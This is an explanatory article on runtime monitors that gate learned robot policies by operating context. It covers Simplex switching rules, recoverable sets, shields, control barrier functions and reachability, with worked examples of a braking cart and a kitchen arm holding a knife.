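# Runtime monitors that gate learned robot policies by operating context

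## What does it mean to gate a robot policy by its operating context?

A runtime monitor checks, while a robot works, whether the situation or the robot's next action is safe. It is separate from the controller that proposes the action. Gating an action means allowing, altering or blocking it based on the monitor's result. The general approach is called runtime assurance, and it is older than the current wave of robot learning. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists uses in road vehicles, walking robots, air traffic control and aircraft collision avoidance.

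The controller being gated is now a learned policy. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes the usual kind as a deep neural network that maps sensory observations to control targets and is trained to imitate demonstrations. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a large pretrained policy of this sort that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "wipe the table", and outputs robot actions. OpenVLA, an open model that *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists among the representative systems, has 7 billion parameters.

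The operating context consists of the facts about task, tool, people and surroundings that decide which constraints apply at a given moment. Suppose a robot arm sweeps its gripper across a kitchen table at half a metre per second. If the gripper holds a sponge and nobody is near, the worst outcome is a wet table. If it holds a knife and someone is sitting there, the same motion can cut that person's hand. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, use a knife to make the point that risk depends on the combination of the tool and the people nearby. A sharp tool may be harmless in an empty room, and a sponge may pose no danger to a person nearby. The risk also depends on which way the blade points.

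### One control cycle

The cycle begins with an observation made up of one or more camera images and, for many policies, readings of the arm's joints. Li and colleagues note that some VLA policies take in only images.

The network then needs time to compute. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, put a VLA policy's forward pass at 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the joints need a new target at least 50 times a second. Designers close this gap by having the policy output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. A chunk typically covers half a second to two seconds of motion at 10 to 50 actions per second. The actions are nearly always target positions for the joints or gripper.

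The monitor then checks the proposed action before it reaches the motors. Any action it allows goes to the joint servo, a feedback loop that runs up to 1,000 times a second and turns the gap between the actual and target positions into torque. The servo has no information about knives or people. Zhang and Deng point out that it cannot distinguish an intended contact from an obstacle, and that it pushes harder as the error grows until something yields or a limit trips.

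Actual set-ups vary. *Differentiate-and-Inject*, a 2026 paper on VLA training, runs a UR3 industrial arm from a policy that outputs 25 actions a second. The system splits each 40-millisecond action into five smaller steps to match the arm's native 125 commands a second, and executes each chunk of actions to the end before it queries the network again. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes a small arm that receives ten joint targets at a time. At the intended 30 actions a second, ten targets cover a third of a second, but bench measurements gave only 18.5 to 19.9 actions a second because cameras, communication and inference also take time.

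These rates matter for safety because the policy receives no new observations during a chunk. In the simulations of *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that varies a robot's hardware settings, one policy produces an action every 50 milliseconds but runs its network only once every eight actions, or every 400 milliseconds. In that time the knife in the example travels 20 centimetres. If the control rate is cut to 5 actions a second, the interval grows to 1.6 seconds and the distance to 80 centimetres. Acting without new observations accounted for about 78 percent of that policy's performance loss at the slower rate, even though the simulated objects, unlike people, do not move on their own.

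The monitor's place in the cycle therefore matters. *Pre-VLA* (2026) checks each whole chunk before the robot executes any of it. That can catch a bad plan, but if the person reaches for the salt a tenth of a second after the check, the approval is out of date. A monitor just above the UR3's servo could check every 8 milliseconds, during which the knife moves 4 millimetres, but it would have to finish each check within that time. Li and colleagues count the risk of a correct intervention arriving too late to help among the basic problems of VLA safety.

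### Why one fixed limit does not work

A classic monitor checks a safety constraint on an explicit state, a list of physical quantities such as positions and speeds. Hobbs and colleagues write the constraint as φ(x) ≥ 0, where x is the state. In their example, two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, so φ is the distance between them minus 30, and a negative value means a violation.

The kitchen arm could have a constraint of the same form:

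φ(x) = d(x) − d_min

Here d(x) is the distance from the held object to the nearest person, and d_min is the smallest distance the designers allow. No single d_min suits both the knife and the sponge. Suppose half a metre is right for the knife. (This figure is illustrative; Wu and colleagues set 10 centimetres between robot and human in their cutting example.) If half a metre always applies, the robot cannot wipe the table in front of a seated person or hand anyone the sponge. If d_min is zero, which suits the sponge, the knife may touch skin. At 20 centimetres, the robot still cannot use the sponge where it is needed, and the knife crosses the margin in 0.4 seconds, the length of one chunk in the *LIBERO-RIG* set-up.

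The way out is to let the limit depend on the context c:

φ(x, c) = d(x) − d_min(c)

The sponge and the knife now have different distance limits. The context can also change a speed limit, a permitted orientation or a maximum force, and it can switch a constraint on or off.

Published research supports both halves of the dilemma. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that overly conservative separation and speed limits can prevent useful physical interaction, and that contact through a sharp tool calls for additional criteria. The safety definition in *ANNIE* (2025) builds on a technical specification for robots that work beside people. Under that definition, a robot cleaning up with a soft tool never commits a violation, but a robot using a dangerous tool in a workspace shared with a person can cause severe harm. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke,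 Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a working system that makes this kind of distinction. It let a robot arm carry a dry sponge over a laptop but kept the arm out of that space when it carried a cup of water. They also wanted the robot to "be slower or more cautious when holding a knife".

### What a monitor can do

A monitor's verdict has to lead to something. In rough order of severity, the options are:

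1. Warn. A tone sounds or a light comes on, and the arm carries on as before.
2. Slow down. The knife follows the same path at, say, half the speed, which gives the person twice the time to move away.
3. Clip the action. The gate pulls a command that exceeds a limit back to the nearest permitted value. For a single command u with a permitted range from −1 to 1, Hobbs and colleagues give the formula max(−1, min(1, u)).
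4. Replace the action. The robot draws the blade back instead of completing the sweep. The new action may come from a fallback controller, a simpler trusted controller that acts when the monitor overrules the learned policy.
5. Hand over to a person, who takes control or tells the robot what to do.
6. Stop.

The fourth option covers two large families of methods. In the Simplex architecture, a decision module switches to the fallback controller. A safety filter may instead search for a safe action close to the one the policy proposed.

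Hobbs and colleagues recount an incident in which a system escalated from warnings to taking control. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona and the aircraft went into a dive. The cockpit first sounded an altitude warning, then a command to pull up. When the pilot did not respond, the aircraft's automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could override the pilot without any information about why the pilot was failing. This approach is attractive for neural networks because it does not require understanding what happens inside the controller.

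The list is ordered by how much each step interferes with the task, which is a poor guide to how safe the result is. A robot arm has a sixth option that an aircraft in flight lacks, but a servo that holds its position does not remove the danger if the blade is already against someone's hand. Handing over to a person also has limits. Nobody can take over a knife within 400 milliseconds, and *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) notes that a robot that defers too readily can overwhelm its operators and add delay.

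### Operating context and operational design domain

Engineers who work on automated driving use a related term, the operational design domain, for the conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this definition from the engineering body SAE. Aviation has also adopted the idea for machine-learning components. The makers fix the domain in advance, and an approval can be based on it, whereas the operating context is the current conditions.

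Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, defines the relation exactly. His example vehicle may drive only on motorways, only where there are no pedestrians, and only up to 60 kilometres an hour. Sensors supply the current value of each attribute, and the vehicle is inside its domain exactly when it meets all three conditions. Monitoring the domain is therefore a yes-or-no test of whether the vehicle is inside it.

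Suppose the makers of the kitchen arm designed it for homes with only adults and for a fixed list of tools that includes the knife. If a toddler walks in, the robot has left its design domain, and the limits its designers chose for adults are no longer reliable. If an adult sits down beside the knife, the robot is still inside its domain and may keep working, but under stricter limits. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) add that leaving the domain is not necessarily dangerous, since it means only that performance may drop. But a knife moving towards an adult is dangerous even inside the domain, and a monitor that checks only whether the robot is in its domain would miss that danger.

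The two ideas do overlap. The draft standard for describing such domains, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), gives an example of a domain that itself includes a context-dependent limit: the vehicle's top speed is 70 kilometres an hour on dry days and 40 in the rain. The draft's responses when a vehicle is about to leave its domain also resemble the list above: switch to a degraded mode, demand that a human take over, or bring the vehicle to a condition of minimal risk.

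### Why the check sits outside the policy

Gating is needed because training, though it helps, has not yet produced the simpler solution, a policy that never proposes a dangerous action. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tests VLA-type policies on 200 household tasks with explicit safety rules. Fine-tuning on demonstrations with safety annotations raised the share of tasks completed safely from near zero to between 7.5 and 29.8 percent, and more demonstrations of the same kind did not close the gap.

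Engineers also cannot yet prove that a large policy is safe. Formal verification of a neural network checks whether any input in a stated region can produce a forbidden output. If none can, the result covers every input in the region, including those that no test would reach. But the problem is NP-complete in general, so in practice the computation needed can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The networks in their competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and OpenVLA is about fifty times the size of the largest.

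Size is only part of the difficulty. ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance network and a classic benchmark in the competition, has 13,000 parameters and only five input numbers, so one can specify what it must never do in terms of those numbers. The properties checked for image networks are much narrower. One benchmark uses deliberately shallow and narrow vision transformers, and the task is to verify whether a picture's label stays the same when each pixel value shifts by at most 1/255. Proving that a policy will never swing a knife at a person in any kitchen would be far harder. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) likewise reports that verification has made substantial progress for controllers with a short state vector as input, but that controllers with camera images as input remain hard to verify.

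*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) gives good evidence that a small safety component can be verified. The paper splits a robot's controller in two. A large model handles images and language and passes a short vector of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units, which also receives readings such as laser distances and chooses the final action. The paper verifies only the small network and requires the safety property to hold for every vector the large model could send, so that a hallucination in the large model cannot break it. The guarantee is probabilistic and covers only part of the input space; a runtime check handles the rest. In simulation, the combination produced no safety violations. However, the properties concerned distances and positions, and the robots were moving through space without tools, so the results are not yet evidence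 about robots that handle knives.

Hobbs and colleagues give another reason for the separation. A monitor has to keep the system safe but does not have to perform the task, so it is generally easier to verify, and the proof still holds when someone retrains or replaces the policy. They also caution that engineers still need some confidence in the controller that the monitor guards.

### Two difficulties

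The formula φ(x, c) ≥ 0 hides two problems, one in each argument.

A monitor needs a source for the context c and a set of rules that follow from it. Sinha and colleagues describe contextual hazards, where safety depends on the wider situation as well as the robot's physical state, and they consider it infeasible to list every common-sense constraint a general-purpose robot would need. According to *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), most work on safety rules expressed in language assumes that the context is given and focuses on enforcement. That paper's own system, CORE, infers the rules from camera images. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) reports that in 30 trials with a four-legged robot, CORE's remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, and none came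 from failing to enforce a correct boundary. Thirty trials are few, but they suggest that enforcing a boundary may be easier than working out where it should be.

The other problem is measuring the state x. The arm's joint sensors give the gripper's position easily and precisely, but not the position of the person's hand or the direction of the blade. A VLA policy does not report these either, since it outputs target positions for the arm. Whatever it has extracted about the hand and the blade is in its latent state, an internal vector whose entries have no labels or units. Dario and colleagues observe that traditional safety monitors work well where engineers can measure the relevant states and formalise the hazards, but that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. A monitor for the knife must therefore either obtain d(x) through its own perception system,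 which may well be another network that nobody can verify, or work without d(x).

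## How does a monitor decide when to hand control to a simpler controller?

Assuming the monitor has a reliable explicit state, it must still decide when to overrule the learned policy. If it switches to the fallback controller too early, the robot gets little work done, but waiting until the robot has crossed a limit is too late because moving machinery cannot stop instantly. The Simplex architecture lets the unverified controller act for as long as the fallback controller could still take over and keep the system safe.

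### From factory upgrades to neural networks

Simplex began as a way to replace software in running machinery. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated control software because a bad update could halt production. The usual protection against failures was to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. This did not help with upgrades, because the new version's output was ignored if only a minority of the computers ran it, and if a majority ran it, the plant was exposed to any bug it contained.

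One approach is to run different controllers that need not produce the same output, provided that each meets the same safety requirements. One controller can then be new and complex while another is simple and trusted. In a demonstration of this approach, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, and audience members could insert any bug they liked into the control program without degrading the balance.

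Sha returned to the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarises its design as a switch between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose one sorting program is fast but too complex to verify, and another is slow but proved correct. A computer can run the fast program, check whether its output is in order, and use the slow one if the output is wrong or late.

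There may be no way to tell whether a motor command is correct, so Sha proposes checking only what state it would lead to. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that a secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can stabilise.

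A Simplex system for a robot has three parts: the learned policy, the fallback controller, and a decision module that chooses which of their commands to send to the motors.

### Admissible and recoverable states

A state x is admissible if it meets every constraint at that moment, written φ(x) ≥ 0. Even from an admissible state, a later violation can be unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot stop in time.

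A state is recoverable if the fallback controller, taking over in that state, would keep the system out of unsafe states from then on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable set R as the largest set of states in which no state is unsafe and every action by the fallback controller leads to a state still in R. The set depends on both the fallback controller and the hazard. For example, a car approaching a wall has fewer recoverable states if its brakes are weaker.

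Let f(x, u) be the state one control cycle later if the system is in state x and carries out command u. The forward switching condition, which tells the decision module to switch to the fallback controller, is then:

f(x, u) is not in R

The condition applies to the state that the command would produce, because a module that tested only whether the current state was in R could detect the problem one cycle too late.

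### A cart in front of a wall

For example, a cart might be moving towards a wall at 1 m/s and able to brake at 2 m/s². The monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the learned policy could accelerate it at 2 m/s². The fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. Braking at a from speed v, the cart stops in a distance of v²/(2a), which here is 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m.

Switching at 0.25 m would be too late. Suppose the cart is 0.26 m from the wall at one check. It could still stop, so the monitor lets the policy act, and the policy accelerates. At the next check the cart is 0.15 m from the wall and moving at 1.2 m/s, which takes 0.36 m to stop. The monitor has to allow for everything the policy could do before the next check:

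- Distance travelled until the next check: 1 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.11 m
- Speed at the next check: 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 m/s
- Braking distance from that speed: 1.2²/(2 × 2) = 0.36 m

The switch must therefore come at about 0.47 m, nearly twice the braking distance.

This figure assumes the worst possible command. If the monitor also checks the proposed command, it can often wait longer before switching. A policy that proposes to continue at 1 m/s would use 0.10 m before the next check and 0.25 m to brake, so the monitor can allow that command down to 0.35 m. Phan and colleagues list both methods: the monitor can shrink R by the most that the state could change in one cycle and check only the current state, or it can simulate the proposed command for one step. Simulating the command takes more computation but interrupts the policy less often.

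People may disable a monitor that interrupts them unnecessarily. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the designers of the F-16's ground-collision system used a 1995 study to address this problem. Pilots in the study flew towards the ground and began a recovery when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot warned that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

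### The safety argument

The proof that the switching rule works is an induction over control cycles:

1. The system starts in a state in R.
2. Suppose it is in R at some cycle. If the policy's command would lead to another state in R, the decision module passes it, and the next state is in R. Otherwise the fallback controller acts, and the next state is in R by the definition of R.
3. The state is therefore in R at every cycle, and R contains no unsafe states.

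The cart example shows both cases in step 2. The cart is 0.50 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s when the policy commands full acceleration. That would leave the cart 0.39 m from the wall at 1.2 m/s, and it would need 0.36 m to stop, so the monitor allows the command. At the next check, the policy commands full acceleration again. That would leave the cart 0.26 m from the wall at 1.4 m/s, and it would need 0.49 m to stop, so the monitor rejects the command and brakes. The cart stops 3 cm short of the wall.

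The proof holds for any learned policy, but it assumes that the constraint stays the same from one cycle to the next. When a monitor gates by operating context, the constraint can change. Suppose the cart is 0.6 m from a bench and moving at 1 m/s when someone sits down there, and the required clearance rises from zero to half a metre. Stopping with that clearance takes 0.75 m, so the state is no longer in R, even though the policy did not cause the change. If the robot causes the change itself, for instance by picking up a knife, the monitor can block that action until the state is recoverable under the stricter limit. If a person causes it, the monitor must already have kept the robot in a state that is recoverable under that limit.

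### Finding the recoverable set

For the cart, a formula gives R. For a machine with many joints, computing R in advance may be intractable, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the available methods can produce a set much smaller than the true one. A monitor that uses such a small set blocks many harmless commands.

A monitor can instead test single states during operation. It simulates the fallback controller from the state that the command would produce. It passes the command if the simulated path stays admissible and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still. The F-16 system similarly keeps predicting its recovery manoeuvre and begins it when the predicted path would come too close to the terrain. If disturbances make the motion uncertain, one simulated path is not enough, so online reachability analysis computes a set that contains every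 state the disturbances could produce. Checking states during operation removes the need for a large precomputed set, but it takes more computation. It still relies on an accurate model of the machine, and predictions become less accurate the further ahead they run.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that also removes the need to verify the fallback controller beforehand. An unverified planner proposes a sequence of commands at each cycle. The first is the policy's command, and the rest bring the system to a state in which it can safely remain, such as a car parked at the roadside. If the decision module can show that the sequence is safe, it stores the sequence and executes the first command. If the sequence is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module executes the next command from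 the sequence it stored earlier. By induction, the stored sequence is always safe, because the first one is safe and only another safe one can replace it.

Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s steered by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. Two aircraft collided when the networks had sole control, whereas 15 aircraft using Black-Box Simplex crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart. A module that rejects every command would satisfy the paper's safety theorem, so the paper also proves that the policy keeps control throughout if all its commands are recoverable and if the planner and decision module recognise a safe sequence whenever one exists.

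A component-based design also frees engineers from having to verify the whole system in a single proof. Each component has a contract that states what the component guarantees and what it assumes about its inputs. The cart's range sensor might guarantee a distance accurate to 2 cm, assuming that nothing covers the lens. The brake might guarantee a deceleration of 2 m/s², assuming a dry floor. The decision module's proof can then use these guarantees as assumptions. Hobbs and colleagues consider this approach especially suited to Simplex, whose parts are simple and separate. If engineers replace the sensor with one that offers the same guarantee, they only need to recheck the sensor's contract.

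### Giving control back

Phan and colleagues note that in traditional Simplex, the fallback controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is more suitable after a faulty software update than after one bad movement by a household robot. Their Neural Simplex adds a reverse switching condition, which the decision module uses to determine when to return control to the learned policy.

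If the reverse condition were just the opposite of the forward one, the cart might brake at one check, accelerate at the next and brake again. Phan and colleagues propose two stricter conditions. One returns control to the policy when a simulation shows that the policy would not trigger another switch within a set number of steps, and the other does so when the state is far enough from the switching boundary. They say the choice of reverse condition does not affect safety, and the induction supports this claim as long as the forward check still runs at every cycle. But rapid switching can wear out actuators, and alternating between two controllers that are each stable can make the whole system unstable. Designers can prevent rapid switching with a dwell time, a minimum period for which the fallback controller stays in charge.

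Neural Simplex also retrains the policy while the fallback controller is driving. The policy continues to propose commands, which the system simulates without executing them, and the training algorithm penalises those that are unrecoverable. An experiment with a simulated pendulum supported the use of penalties. Phan and colleagues trained policies with two algorithms for a million time steps each and tested them from 1,000 random starting states. In one version of the training, the fallback controller's action replaced each unrecoverable one, and the learner saw only the replacement. The resulting policies produced an unrecoverable action in every test run. The policies that received a penalty for their own bad actions produced none. A monitor that silently corrects a policy during training may therefore leave it dependent on the correction. (How a VLA policy behaves after an override is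 a separate problem.)

### Two tests with learned controllers

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built Simplex systems for two real machines. They ran the neural network in one virtual machine and the monitor, fallback controller and motor commands in another on the same chip, so that a crash or cyberattack in the first could not corrupt the second.

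Their first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm keeps upright. Its state consists of two angles and two angular speeds. The monitor combines them into one number, which is 0 at perfect balance and reaches 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The fallback controller takes over when the number reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls below 0.1. When an experimenter pushed the pole hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the fallback controller brought it back. This monitor tests only the current state, and the paper acknowledges that a guarantee would need the one-step prediction that the induction requires. The authors left the prediction out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious, and they never saw the omission cause a failure.

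The second machine was a rover that drove down a 20-metre corridor. Its network steered using three distances from a laser scanner, and the monitor used the same distances to define three zones around obstacles. The fallback controller capped the speed at 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle zone. In the innermost zone, it stopped the rover until a person approved a restart. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop command came within one 100-millisecond scan. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's outputs, the speed caps were enough for the rover to finish the course. The team set the caps by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor, so they have good test results but no proof that the rover is safe.

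In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. The learned policy could drive at up to 1 m/s, and the fallback controller, a simple steering rule, at up to 0.5 m/s. To estimate the recoverable set, they simulated the fallback controller about 1.19 million times from different starting positions on random paths. They also stopped one policy's training early to make it unsafe. The table gives their results over 30 runs per controller on a square track with sharp corners.

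| Controller | Largest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained policy alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained policy with Simplex | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Undertrained policy alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained policy with Simplex | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fallback controller alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

Both policies broke the 1-metre limit on their own but stayed within it with Simplex. However, the fully trained policy with Simplex was no faster than the fallback controller alone and strayed further from the path, so the learned policy added nothing useful on this track. The 12.45-second dwell time probably contributed, because the robot covers more than 6 metres in that time at half a metre per second, and the sides of the track were only 7.5 to 10 metres long. On a gently curving track, where the policy rarely needed correction, the policy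 with Simplex was about 9 percent faster than the fallback controller alone.

Neither paper tests the harder parts of the kitchen problem. Their monitors checked a few measured quantities against one fixed set of limits and did not have to recognise a person or a tool.

### Where the argument can fail

The induction is valid, so any objection must be to its assumptions. The 1995 paper by Sha and colleagues already assumes that the system can observe the plant's state. If the cart's range sensor reads 5 cm too high, the monitor switches at a true distance of 0.42 m, and the cart can hit the wall. If engineers know the largest possible error, they can add it to the threshold, so the monitor switches at 0.52 m. Speed errors require a larger margin. If the cart may be moving at 1.1 m/s when the sensor reads 1.0, the threshold rises to 0.54 m. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend checking that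 each component still sends its regular signal and that incoming values are plausible. These measures work for sensors with known error limits, but not for a camera system that may miss a person altogether, because no increase in the switching distance can compensate for that error.

A wrong model of the machine has a similar effect. If a wet floor halves the cart's braking to 1 m/s², the monitor must switch at 0.83 m. Engineers usually compute R for the worst braking they consider possible. The guarantee then holds within that range, but the policy has less room to operate. The range may also be wrong, as the delivery robot shows. Jäger and colleagues predicted from simulations that it would stray at most 0.681 m from the path after a switch, but it strayed 0.936 m because the track's corners were sharper than those on the random paths. The robot stayed within its limit only because the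 limit was well above the prediction.

If the decision module misses one check, the cart can accelerate for 0.2 seconds, and the safe switching distance grows from 0.47 to 0.73 m. Sha and colleagues proposed giving the safety software a higher processor priority than the complex controller, so that the controller cannot take computing time the safety software needs. Black-Box Simplex can handle a check that runs too long because it has already stored a safe command. But if the decision module crashes, another component must deliver the stored commands, which is one reason to run the module on protected hardware.

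The hardest objection to answer is that there may be no good fallback controller. A cart can stop and an aircraft can circle, but a robot arm that freezes with a blade against someone's hand is still dangerous. Even a sound recovery manoeuvre can be wrong in some contexts, so the F-16 system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling. Jäger and colleagues suggest choosing among several fallback controllers according to the situation, but they have not tested this. These controllers can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that deals with the most critical danger first and may enter forbidden airspace to avoid the ground. Black-Box Simplex does not solve the problem either, because its proof starts from a command sequence that is already safe, and switching controllers cannot create such a sequence if none exists.

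## How can a filter correct an action without taking over?

When a Simplex module overrides the learned policy, the policy loses all influence over the motion, even if only part of its command was dangerous. Suppose the kitchen arm is carrying the knife sideways along the table but also drifting towards a seated person. A safety filter can slow the drift to protect the person while still letting the arm finish its sideways movement.

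Like the cart's monitor, a filter has to look ahead. The main kinds of filter do this in different ways, so they require different things from the engineers who build them.

### Shields

A shield is a filter that a computer derives from a written rule and a simple model of the surroundings. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the rule is a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For example, G(distance > 0), where G means "at every step", requires that the knife never touch the person. The model, called an abstraction, has a finite number of states and must allow for everything the surroundings might do.

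The rule and the model together define a game. The robot chooses actions, the environment chooses among the outcomes the model allows, and the robot loses if the game reaches an unsafe state. The winning region W contains the states from which the robot can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome is in W.

Suppose the knife moves along a row of cells towards the person. The command "go" moves it one cell closer. The command "stop" keeps a resting arm in place, but a moving arm may slide one more cell before it comes to rest, and the environment decides whether it does. The game is lost at distance zero. To find W, the algorithm starts with all the safe states and removes any state in which no command is certain to keep the game inside the set. It repeats this until nothing changes. The permitted commands are then:

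| Cells to the person | Arm at rest | Arm moving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | go, stop | go, stop |
| 2 | stop | stop |
| 1 | stop | none |

An arm that is moving when a person is one cell away has not touched anyone yet, but either command could lead to contact, so this state is not in W. The shield therefore also forbids "go" at two cells, even though that command would not cause contact immediately.

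Alshiekh and colleagues give a larger example with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres flow in per second. Once open, the valve can add up to 6 litres before it may close, so the shield prevents it from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

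A shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can check the action the policy chooses and replace it only if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works after training has finished, and the policy needs no information about the shield. The policy can also propose several actions in order of preference, in which case the shield takes the first safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves at least one action available and that it forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. Both proofs depend on the model, so if the real arm can slide two cells, the shield in the table permits a collision.

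The method works well for small problems. For a robot on a 9-by-9 grid with walls and bombs, the computer built the shield in 2 seconds, and only the policies without a shield incurred penalties for violations. A robot arm is much harder to divide into cells. Ten positions for each of six joints make a million states, before the model includes speeds or people.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids the division into cells by limiting how quickly the robot may approach a constraint. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, start with a smooth function h(x) that is zero or positive exactly where the state x is safe. The filter then enforces the condition

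dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

Any suitable increasing function of h can replace α h(x), with the minus sign kept in front. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that engineers often use a constant multiple of h, as here. At the boundary h is zero, so the condition allows no further decrease. Further inside, h may fall, but the maximum rate drops as h gets smaller. Even at that maximum rate, h shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero. Some earlier methods required that h never decrease, which would stop the knife from moving closer to a person even from across the room.

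To apply the condition, the filter needs a model of how commands change the state. For many machines this has the form dx/dt = f(x) + G(x)u, where u is the command. The filter then solves an optimisation problem in every control cycle:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

The filter outputs the permitted command closest to the policy's own. Finding that command is a quadratic program, because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in the command u, and computers can solve quadratic programs quickly.

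For the kitchen arm, h can be the distance to the person minus the required clearance. Suppose the person sits still, h is 0.3 m, α is 2 per second, and the policy directly commands the gripper's velocity. The condition limits the speed of approach to 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 m/s. If the policy commands an approach at 1 m/s and a sideways movement at 0.4 m/s, the filter reduces the approach to 0.6 m/s and leaves the sideways movement unchanged. An approach at 0.5 m/s passes unchanged. When h has fallen to 0.1 m, the limit is 0.2 m/s.

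A larger α lets the arm slow down later. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents this adjustability as the advantage over filters that use only a safe set, which typically intervene only at the edge of that set.

The guarantee assumes that the filter updates the command continuously. If it ran only once per 400-millisecond chunk, an arm moving at 0.6 m/s would travel 0.24 m of the 0.3 m before the next check. With an α of 5, the filter would allow the original 1 m/s, and the knife would go 0.1 m past the limit.

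The choice of h is also difficult. Distance works in this example because the policy sets the velocity directly, but the cart from the Simplex example can brake at no more than 2 m/s². At 0.26 m from the wall, a filter based on distance would limit the cart's speed to 0.52 m/s, and a cart moving at 1 m/s cannot slow to that speed instantly. A valid h must also subtract the braking distance, so h = d − v²/(2a). *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) identifies the main challenges in using these filters as finding a viable h and respecting the limits on commands.

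The function can describe quantities other than distance. *ContactRL* (2025) adds a filter to a learned policy for an arm that touches people. The filter limits the arm's kinetic energy, which limits the force of contact.

Sometimes no command satisfies the condition. Suppose the person's hand moves towards the knife at 1 m/s while h is 0.3 m. The condition lets the gap close at no more than 0.6 m/s, so the arm has to retreat at 0.4 m/s or faster. If it can retreat at only 0.25 m/s, or has a wall behind it, the quadratic program has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides tests that show in advance where a solution exists, but only for systems with linear equations of motion. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that a filter needs a fallback for when the optimisation fails.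 Designers who use a barrier filter therefore still have to find a good fallback controller.

### Safety value functions

Reachability analysis can provide the function that barrier methods leave to the designer. If φ(x) is the safety margin in state x, the safety value function is

V(x) = max over actions of the smallest φ on the path that follows

V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it takes the best possible actions from state x onwards. If V(x) is negative, no sequence of actions can prevent a violation. When people or other disturbances affect the outcome, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines V as the result of a game in which the disturbance always acts in the worst possible way.

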